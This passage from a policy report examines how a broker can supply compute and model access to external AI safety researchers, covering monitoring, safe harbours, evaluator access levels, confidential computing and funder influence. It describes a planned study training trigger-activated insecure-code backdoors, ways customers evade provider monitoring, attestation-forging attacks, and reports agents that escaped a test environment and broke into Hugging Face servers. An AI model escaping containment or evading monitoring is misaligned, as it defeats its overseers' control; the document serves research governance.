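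Customers can also mislead the provider on purpose. They could send meaningless data between servers to disguise the pattern. Or they could train a model for a month at one firm, save a checkpoint and continue at another, which would require somewhere to store the checkpoint but no fast link between the two sites. Neither firm would then know how much computing the customer had used in total, but governments could detect the split by combining the firms' records. Encryption that hides the work from the machine's operator limits monitoring further.

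Even perfect classification would not tell a provider why somebody is training a model. A model trained to deceive people for money and one trained to test a lie detector can use the same chips, for the same time, with the same network traffic. The provider should therefore monitor for technical signs of trouble, such as attacks on other machines or work far above the quota. A broker that runs the scheduler can compare each group's jobs with its approved plan, which the provider cannot do. If the broker rents all its machines through a single account, the provider may see only the combined traffic of 30 groups.

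Monitoring a hosted model is more intrusive because the company can read the questions and answers unless it has agreed not to. Reading them makes misuse easier to detect but causes more false alarms about safety researchers, who often ask about dangerous subjects.

### Suspension and appeal

The provider has to be able to stop a job at once, without asking the broker, because an attack on another customer may do its damage in minutes. But it should freeze the account without deleting anything, because erasing the researchers' checkpoints could turn a mistaken suspension from a delay of a few days into the loss of months of work.

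The broker is the natural first place to appeal a suspension because it has the approved plan and can explain to the provider why the alert occurred. A workable agreement might give the provider one working day to tell the broker what it saw and the broker two more to reply. Somebody at the provider who did not order the suspension would then decide. An evaluator testing a model before its release may need an answer the same day. The broker can't promise that the provider will accept its explanation, but a provider that keeps suspending approved work will find that the arrangement takes more effort than it is worth.

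Each research group should also have its own account. If 30 groups share the broker's account and the provider suspends it because of one group, the other 29 stop work too. Separate accounts let the provider act against only that group, and they make stolen passwords easier to trace.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

Safety researchers are at particular risk of suspension because good tests often break the ordinary usage rules. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, an evaluator has to ask it for that help. Ten thousand such requests from one account look like an attack, and an automatic filter may close the account before a person reviews it.

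In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Companies would promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

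One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a company can judge people's conduct afterwards and still sue anyone who caused harm or ignored the disclosure rules. Deciding in advance whose account should stay open is harder. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities or NAIRR, choose the researchers, and that companies provide a fair way to appeal against suspensions. A broker could choose the researchers and help with appeals.

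Companies have since adopted parts of the idea, mostly for tests they organise themselves. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack its safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a method that defeated them across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar method of defeating its biology safeguards. Participants can attack the model without fear of losing their accounts, but only within the company's chosen subject and dates. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such schemes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

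A company's promises cannot bind prosecutors or other firms. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but it is less clear whether the policy protects a study of bias or deception. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because many of their difficulties came from how companies run their platforms, which an exemption could not change. The technical safe harbour would therefore help many researchers more than the legal one.

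### Looser safeguards for verified researchers

Companies also give some people less restricted models. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for security work with fewer interruptions, and companies could apply for whole teams. An invitation-only tier offered more permissive models to researchers who needed them. Anthropic followed with a verification programme for security professionals. It also takes part in the scheme that gives some life scientists access to its Mythos models.

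These tiers depend on who the user is and, to a lesser extent, on the user's occupation. They work well for security because it is an established profession with employers, clients and published work that a company can check. AI safety researchers are harder to sort, and permission to find software flaws doesn't help someone studying whether a model hides its abilities.

A broker could instead review each project's plan and then request an exemption for that project, specifying the model, the safeguards to relax, the people involved and an end date. This is narrower than a permanent tier, so it is less risky for the company. Because an account without safeguards is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, researchers who receive such access should accept stricter security against theft, such as physical login keys and a fixed list of computers they can connect from.

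### A nonprofit asks to train a flawed model

Suppose a five-person nonprofit in London wants to test whether detection methods can find flaws hidden in a model. It plans to fine-tune an open model with eight billion weights to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the request and secure code otherwise. Training 30 flawed versions and 30 clean ones would take about 200 GPU-hours, and the group asks for 1,000 to allow for failed runs and testing. The broker leases H100s from a cloud firm in Norway.

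The broker checks the charity's registration, its trustees and the five people, and finds no owner in any of the places the US rule covers. It passes the result to the provider, which runs its own sanctions check. One server with eight H100s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, or 1 percent of the threshold, but the charity's use would not count towards it anyway.

The broker's reviewers then ask whether the code has to be truly insecure. For most of the study, the model could instead insert a harmless line that the researchers can recognise. Only a few versions of the model would need to produce realistic flaws, to check that the results carry over. The broker approves the study on condition that the group runs the generated code only on machines without internet access, keeps the weights of the realistic versions private and deletes them after a year. It limits the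 group to eight chips at a time and gives the provider a short description of the project.

In the second week, the provider's security software finds insecure code in the group's storage and freezes the account. The provider can see that one server has been busy, but it can't tell from this whether the model is an experiment or a product. It sends the alert to the broker, which confirms that the code comes from the approved study, and the group resumes work the next day.

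If something goes wrong, the answer to who is responsible depends on which promise somebody broke:

| What happens | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The group publishes weights it agreed to keep private | The nonprofit to the broker, and the broker to the provider if it made the same promise |
| The broker never told the group about one of the provider's rules | The broker |
| Someone steals a password that the group shared by email | The nonprofit, and also the broker if it knew and did not report it |
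| The provider fails to separate customers, and the code damages another customer's files | The provider |
| The broker overlooks a Chinese parent company, and the data centre exceeds the US threshold | The data centre's owner or operator to the US government, with a possible claim against the broker |

As the last row shows, a contract can make the broker pay for a mistake, but it can't transfer the provider's own duties under export law. The provider will therefore want to see the broker's evidence, not just a signed promise.

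The other difficulty is financial liability. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the group is receiving $2,740 of computing, and no sensible trustee would accept unlimited liability for that. Unlimited liability would also do little for the provider, because a five-person charity could not pay for serious harm. The contract could instead cap the charity's liability at a modest sum, except for deliberate breaches, and require the broker to carry insurance for the rest. Like the broker's reviewers, an insurer would probably ask how many of the 30 flawed models need a flaw that could hurt anybody.

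## How can providers and researchers keep their secrets from each other?

A company that lets outsiders examine a private model risks leaking the model's weights, its own training methods or its plans for an unreleased product. Researchers risk exposing their ideas, data or unpublished findings, because whoever owns the machines may be able to read them. That owner may be a rival, and even Anthropic rents chips from a competitor, SpaceX.

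Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that an outside evaluator requires. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires. The problem is mutual if both pairs overlap:

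P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An interpretability researcher, for example, needs to see a model's internal activity, which the company wants to hide. The company also wants proof that the researcher stays within the agreed limits, and the obvious proof is a record of everything the researcher does.

### Research without the weights

Structured access means letting outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. An ordinary API is a simple version. A research API would add functions that most customers don't get. For example, a researcher could send a text and request the activity of the model's 40th layer, and the server would return only those numbers. To fine-tune the model, the researcher would upload examples, and the server would train a separate copy that the researcher could use but not download. The company could still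 monitor use and cut off access, as with an ordinary API.

Researchers can learn something about a model's design even from the numbers it returns. Before a language model picks its next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed table. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the list has 8,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 full sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the list, which is the model's width. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count this among the risks of deeper access. A company can make it harder by returning only a few scores at a time and watching for systematic queries.

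### Three levels of access for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusals, filters on or off | Instructions the company gives the model, topics left out of training, safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 working days |
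| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activity, training towards the evaluator's own objective, direct access to the filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

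With AL1, an evaluator can find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have fulfilled it, and can compare the model with and without its safeguards. But nobody can try every prompt, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

AL2 lets evaluators check whether a little training brings out an ability that prompting didn't reveal. Evaluators also need far fewer queries if they can see token probabilities. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 percent of the time. Asking 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the company reveals the probabilities, one query gives the 30 percent directly. This works only when the model answers immediately, because a model that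 reasons first may reason differently each time.

AL3 allows interpretability research. An evaluator could look in a model's internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or alter that activity and see what the model does. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. By contrast, they think companies can clearly provide AL2.

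The levels are meant to make the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more concrete. Companies that sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order, and expect the match to change as companies' practices do. The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

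Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, use AL2 when capabilities jump, and use AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. A broker's researchers will often need a different combination of access. Someone studying how models represent false statements needs access to internal activity, an AL3 function, but not to the company's internal test reports. Brokers should therefore request the specific functions each project needs rather than a whole level.

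### The RUSI task force

RUSI's framework for secure access, published in May 2026 with support from Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. It lists seven security risks. An outsider could steal the model, learn enough to reconstruct it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Someone could also expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's login details, or exploit an account that should have been closed.

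Shared access has already led to leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025 thieves stole login tokens for a chatbot from the software firm Salesloft and used them to copy large amounts of data from Salesloft customers' Salesforce accounts.

RUSI also rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of the ratings:

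| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | None | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | None | Medium | High |
| Changing the model | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing the training data | None | Medium | Low | High |

Queries carry some risk of theft because a competitor could train its own model on a large number of answers. RUSI considers changing the model the riskiest type of access overall. A company can remove much of that danger by letting researchers change only a separate copy that no customer uses. RUSI's risk ratings are expert judgements, which it calls indicative.

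Most of the recommended safeguards are familiar from computer security. To prevent theft, RUSI suggests using environments that block data exports, logging each session, and requiring evaluators by contract to destroy data afterwards. Physical login keys protect against stolen passwords, and automatic expiry closes forgotten accounts. Companies are responsible for the technical measures and share responsibility with evaluators for most of the procedures and contract terms.

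RUSI also wants developers, evaluators and governments to agree on common terms, set shared standards for granting and withdrawing access, and exchange information about security incidents. Common terms are badly needed because definitions of the access levels already differ. RUSI adopts the levels that Charnock and colleagues devised, but it includes the weights themselves in AL3, which they do not, and puts a model's raw reasoning in AL2, while they put it in AL1. If a broker's contract promised only "AL1 access", its researchers could be unable to read the model's reasoning, so the contract should list each function by name.

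RUSI suggests non-compete clauses for intellectual property to stop evaluators from copying a company's methods. A nonprofit that only tests models could probably accept such a clause, but a small lab that also trains models might have to give up part of its own work. RUSI's safeguards also mainly protect the company, and some of them, such as session logs and reviews of query patterns, let it see more of the researcher's work.

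### Why researchers need privacy

If a company sees an evaluator's test questions, they may end up in its training data, and its next model could then score well by reproducing memorised answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran more cleanly during it. An AI company could detect a test more easily, because it usually knows which account belongs to the evaluator.

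This concern already affects testing. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API. Some companies offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators get this option or how anyone would verify it. Evaluators also have little leverage to demand it, since most evaluations are voluntary for the company.

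Secrecy can make an evaluation worse. After the group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their methods. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by finishing a first round of tests in private and then showing the company how they worked.

A researcher who rents raw chips can have even more to lose, because without special protection, whoever controls the host machine can read the code, data and model in its memory. The code may be the most valuable thing a small lab with a new training method owns.

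### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses hardware to stop a machine's operator from reading the work on it. On an AI server, an Nvidia GPU and an Intel or AMD processor have to provide this protection together. The process has five steps:

1. The processor creates an enclave, a protected area in which the researcher's software runs as a separate virtual machine. It encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the operator never has.
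2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It accepts only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature, and it blocks the rest of the host from its memory.
3. The GPU and the enclave agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. They use these keys to encrypt the data they send each other.
4. The GPU and the processor each produce a signed report on the software they have started. This is called remote attestation. The researcher's own computer checks the signatures and compares the reports with the values it expects.
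5. If everything matches, the researcher's computer releases the key to the data and code, which have so far been on the provider's disk in encrypted form. Software in the enclave decrypts them and starts work.

Nvidia has not published many of the details of the H100's confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by tracing the GPU's software and scanning what the host could read. They found 44 separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurements, which the researcher's computer compares with a list from Nvidia. Data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted so that the chip can calculate with it, and a firewall has to keep the host out. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the control locations they probed returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and they want Nvidia to explain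 what these are for.

Attestation proves which software started but not that it is safe. A researcher who can't audit a whole operating system has to rely on someone who can. A broker could audit one standard setup and publish the expected measurements for all its users.

The same method can protect a company's weights. A company could load a private model into an enclave on a neutral machine, where an evaluator could query it but not copy it, and the company would never see the queries. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration of this, but it could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

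### The cost in speed

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two small models on one H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used up to eight B200s:

| Work | Chips | Cost of confidential mode |
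|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% fewer tokens a second |
| Answering questions, Qwen3-30B | 1 H100 | 17.5% fewer |
| Answering questions, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% fewer |
| Answering questions, modified software | 1 B200 | About 1% fewer |
| Answering questions, a model of 229 billion weights | 8 B200s | About 3% fewer |
| Training | 8 B200s | Each step 11–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

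Wang and colleagues reported their two results as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divided the gap by the slower speed. They also ran their tests with the security feature Secure Boot switched off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in low figures, though they also published unfavorable ones. Their tests of standard and modified software used different models, so that comparison is less exact than it looks.

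Most of the loss on a single chip comes from the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each round of tokens:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A round normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so this made it about 50% longer. Software that bundles the instructions avoids nearly all of the extra time. On an H200, *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a large slowdown for small inputs and small batches, but the slowdown shrank as inputs and batches grew. Running an open model over a billion tokens in large batches should therefore lose little speed.

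Most safety projects could afford this. A 13 percent slowdown would add 624 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $2.74 each, to the study of 30 fine-tuning runs. The added cost may matter less than losing the usual tools for measuring what a GPU is doing, which confidential mode turns off because they could leak information. Researchers may prefer to debug on an ordinary machine with made-up data and move to the enclave once the code works.

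### Jobs that need many chips

The protection is weaker when several chips work together. NVIDIA offers a mode for H100 and H200 servers in which one protected virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and their four switches. This mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, so someone who managed to tap a link might be able to read the traffic. B200s encrypt these links. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18 percent loss of link bandwidth, and short messages took about four times as long.

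Jobs that run across several servers face a bigger obstacle. A network card normally reads a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor, where software encrypts it at roughly 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Large training clusters often give each GPU a network link about five times as fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a real job, but pretraining on hundreds of chips could be much slower. A newer standard would let trusted devices exchange data directly, but the system they tested did not support it yet.

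Most outside safety research fits on one server, so it avoids this obstacle, but the server must be fairly new. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting confidential computing. The A100s in the CAIS cluster predate these generations, so a broker that accepts donated A100s has to protect secrets some other way.

### When the owner attacks the machine

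Confidential computing is least reliable against someone who can open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a processor and its memory. With it, they extracted the keys an up-to-date Intel system uses to sign its attestation reports, which let them forge reports. They presented a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. AMD's newest server processors were vulnerable to a related attack.

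Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to stop physical attacks, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that users have to trust their cloud provider. But researchers who rent from a rival want this protection because they don't trust the rival. The best defence so far is to check that the processor is in a known, secure building, which helps little if the rival owns the building.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from the first AMD processors with the current form of protection. Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks on the H100. A hostile host could see some information about the commands passing between the processor and the GPU, and estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took.

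Despite these attacks, an enclave still stops a curious employee, another customer or an intruder with ordinary administrator rights from reading the work. Any of these is probably a more common danger than a cloud firm attacking its own servers, which would risk its whole business. For patients' records or hazardous test questions, an enclave at a neutral provider is worth the extra cost. A small lab with one valuable idea should still keep it off a direct competitor's machines.

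### Cheaper protection

A researcher can avoid much of the problem by choosing a provider that doesn't compete with them. A university or government centre has little use for a startup's training code, and a cloud firm that builds no models has less use for it than one that builds its own. A broker with several providers can consider this when it assigns projects. The NAIRR Pilot takes a similar precaution by hiding some proposals from its corporate partners.

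Renting whole servers helps too. If only one group uses a machine, other customers have far fewer ways to spy on that group, and the provider can wipe the disks afterwards. The group can also encrypt its stored files with its own key. None of this stops the operator from reading the data while the machine is processing it.

A provider might agree by contract not to read researchers' work without a stated reason, not to train on it, and to delete it within 30 days. The contract should also cover backups and logs, because copies of deleted files may remain there.

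It is hard to tell whether a provider has kept such a promise, but an evaluator can check part of it. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 test questions of similar difficulty and keeps 200 of them away from the company. A year later, the company's new model gets 80 percent of the 800 exposed questions right and only 60 percent of the others. The standard error of that gap is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 800 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.037

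The 20-point gap is more than five times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The model has probably learned from the exposed questions, though they may have leaked by another route. This check works only once, because the company has now seen the other 200 questions too. It also can't show whether an employee read the questions and told a colleague.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) bind the people who see a secret to keep it. A useful NDA names the information it covers, what the other side may use it for, and when the duty ends. It should bind both sides, since a company's standard form may protect only the company. It also has to allow researchers to publish their findings. NDAs cost little, but enforcing one can be very expensive. If a large company announces a method much like a small lab's, the lab would have to prove that the company did not invent it independently,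 and may be unable to afford the lawsuit.

### What a broker can hide

A broker can hide a researcher's identity by sending work to the provider under a label such as "project 17". The provider then can't single out a known critic or guess from a name what the study is about. But the US rule on remote access makes providers check some customers' ownership, so complete anonymity is rarely possible. The broker could give the names to the provider's compliance staff but not to its researchers. Even then, somebody who knows the field may recognise a group from its experiments.

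A broker that works with several companies can also conceal the provider. A company might offer an unreleased model through the broker under a code name, so that researchers could test it without learning which company was about to release something. This secrecy is fragile too, because asking a model who made it often reveals the provider, and its style can be recognisable.

Concealing the project itself from the provider is more useful. The broker reads the full proposal and tells the provider only what it needs to know, such as the number of chips, the risks and the end date. MOSIS did the reverse when it kept chip factories' confidential details from students. On an ordinary machine, though, the provider can still look at the work once it starts, so the researcher also needs a contract that forbids this or an enclave that prevents it.

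The broker's own reviewers could also leak secrets. In a small field, the best person to judge a proposal may be working on the same idea. Applicants should be able to name a few people who must not see their proposal, and reviewers should sign an NDA before they read anything.

### What hides research also hides misuse

A provider that can't read an experiment also can't see whether the user is removing a model's safeguards in order to sell it to criminals. Confidential computing defeats some of the provider's controls but not all of them:

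| Control | Does it work if the provider can't see inside? |
|---|---|
| Checking who the researcher is | Yes |
| Limiting chips and hours | Yes |
| Blocking network connections | Yes |
| Scanning files for malicious code | No |
| Reading prompts and answers | No |
| Shutting the machine down | Yes |

Gu and colleagues note that the technology was never meant to guarantee that a machine stays available, so the provider can always stop a job. But the provider loses most of the evidence it would use to decide when to stop one.

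One compromise is to give the provider usage totals without any content. These can expose a secret attempt to train a very large model, but not the removal of a small model's safeguards. They can also leak a little information, since a rival might infer from a sudden jump in use that a small lab has started an important run. Weekly figures are therefore safer for the researcher than hourly ones.

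Attestation is a better option, because the provider can check an enclave's report as well. The broker could write a small outer program that blocks internet access and allows only approved models to load. The enclave would prove to the provider that this program was running without revealing the experiment inside it, which the researcher could change as often as necessary. Building such a program would take skilled engineers, and one mistake in it could affect every project.

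The third possibility is inspection by the broker alone. The enclave would keep logs that only the broker could decrypt. If the provider raised an alarm, the broker would read them and answer only whether the work matched its approval. It could also check sessions at random. If it inspects a share p of them and someone misuses n sessions, the chance that it looks at one or more of those is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

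If 5 percent of sessions are checked at random, someone who misuses 20 sessions has a 64 percent chance of being caught in a check at least once, while someone who needs only one session has a 5 percent chance. Random checks therefore work against persistent misuse, but quick, dangerous jobs need closer review before they start.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect resistance from companies, which would lose some control over evaluations. How much a company resists will probably depend on what it stands to lose. A cloud firm that rents out chips for work on open models has little reason to insist on reading the experiments. A company that lends its own unreleased model without safeguards would get much of the blame for any harm, and it may refuse to rely on someone else's decision. It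 might accept automatic filters that alert the broker first, provided it could see the relevant messages if the broker couldn't explain an alert.

Privacy can be stricter for some projects than for others. Bucknall and colleagues would allow the most secrecy for tests that contain national security information and expect more openness elsewhere. An ordinary study of an open model should need only a provider that isn't a competitor, a clear contract, and occasional checks by the broker.

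A broker that inspects the work of 30 groups also holds their secrets, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. It can limit the damage by deleting logs after a few months and by encrypting them so that opening one requires both its own key and the researcher's. A thief who broke into the broker would then be unable to read the logs. A researcher with something to hide could refuse to hand over the second key, but the broker could end the project in response.

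## Can research stay independent of the company that supplies the computing?

Encryption can stop a provider from reading an experiment, but the provider still decides whether the researcher gets computing next year. A researcher who depends on that decision may avoid questions or soften findings that are awkward for the provider, even if nobody asks them to. The pressure is usually weaker when the provider supplies chips than when it supplies a model. A cloud firm has little stake in what researchers discover about an open model, whereas an AI company that lets researchers study its own model is helping them find fault with its product.

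### How much funders sway results

There are few good measurements of how sponsorship affects AI research, so the best evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors, in a review for the medical review network Cochrane. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as independent ones, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference, so it may come from earlier choices, such as which rival drug to test against.

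The gap can be far wider when a finding threatens the sponsor's whole business. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The ties may not have changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies could pick scientists who already agreed with them. If sponsors mostly pick researchers who already agree with them, a broker could remove much of the bias by choosing the researchers itself, but it could do less about researchers who become more favorable to the sponsor once they have the money.

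Funders also influence what researchers study. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of industry's effect on research agendas, 19 of which compared topics by funder. Companies favoured work on things they could sell.

In AI, the company often chooses the research question. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of whether criminals could fine-tune the model for weapons or hacking. METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow. Its recommendations had to concern further tests or ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. The review improved the tests, but it did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

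OpenAI has since published four areas that it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a list saves researchers from guessing what the company will support, but it also gives groups that rely on OpenAI a reason to avoid other subjects.

### Who can hold back a finding

Companies in other fields also commonly review papers before publication. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) read the protocols of 647 industry-sponsored medical trials. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 gave the company the right to review or block the manuscript.

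METR's gpt-oss review needed OpenAI's approval under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked for one material change. METR removed a comparison between the published paper on the tests and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence about how OpenAI had responded to a request for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous. This was the only urgent recommendation that METR still thought OpenAI had not fully met.

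Recent agreements are more specific. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had already examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents.

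| Project | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's gpt-oss review | The whole post, which needs its approval | Disclose that it made a material edit |
| METR's report on four companies | Non-public evidence | Write the text without editorial control by the companies |
| Transluce's pilot | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
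| Apollo's pilot | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The ban on results about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms, because outsiders have no other way to learn about such models. Transluce will examine at least one of them and give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, but it will publish only findings about released models. The committee is a better audience than the product team, but it is hardly an outside one. Its members come from the Foundation's board, where nine of the 11 directors also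 sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

Companies have more power over their own staff's papers than over outside researchers' papers. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes an economist's departure over the alleged suppression of research, which OpenAI denies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work on the risks of highly capable AI. Both accounts come from people who had fallen out with OpenAI, and they concern employees rather than outside researchers.

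### Losing access, or getting a job

Researchers who study social media have already seen a company withdraw access. After Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, a coalition of technology researchers surveyed 167 people. According to Reuters, respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so the survey does not measure the share of all research that X disrupted. About half also worried that X might sue them.

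OpenAI's agreements create a similar incentive on a smaller scale. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the larger assessment. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

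The prospect of a job may sway researchers more subtly. More than a third of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company, and a fellow who hopes to do the same has a reason not to annoy it. The closest measurement comes from the US patent office, where Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted over 10% more patents to firms that later hired them and were also lenient towards other likely employers.

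In AI safety, evaluators and companies recruit from the same small group of people. Balesni, one of the OpenAI researchers whose dismissal caused the dispute in October, was a founding member of Apollo. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods would need to apply to job offers as well as past employment, because the prospect of an offer might influence a report.

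### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR reported in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

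*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying of the researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

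The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, to some extent, from one another. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three add that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

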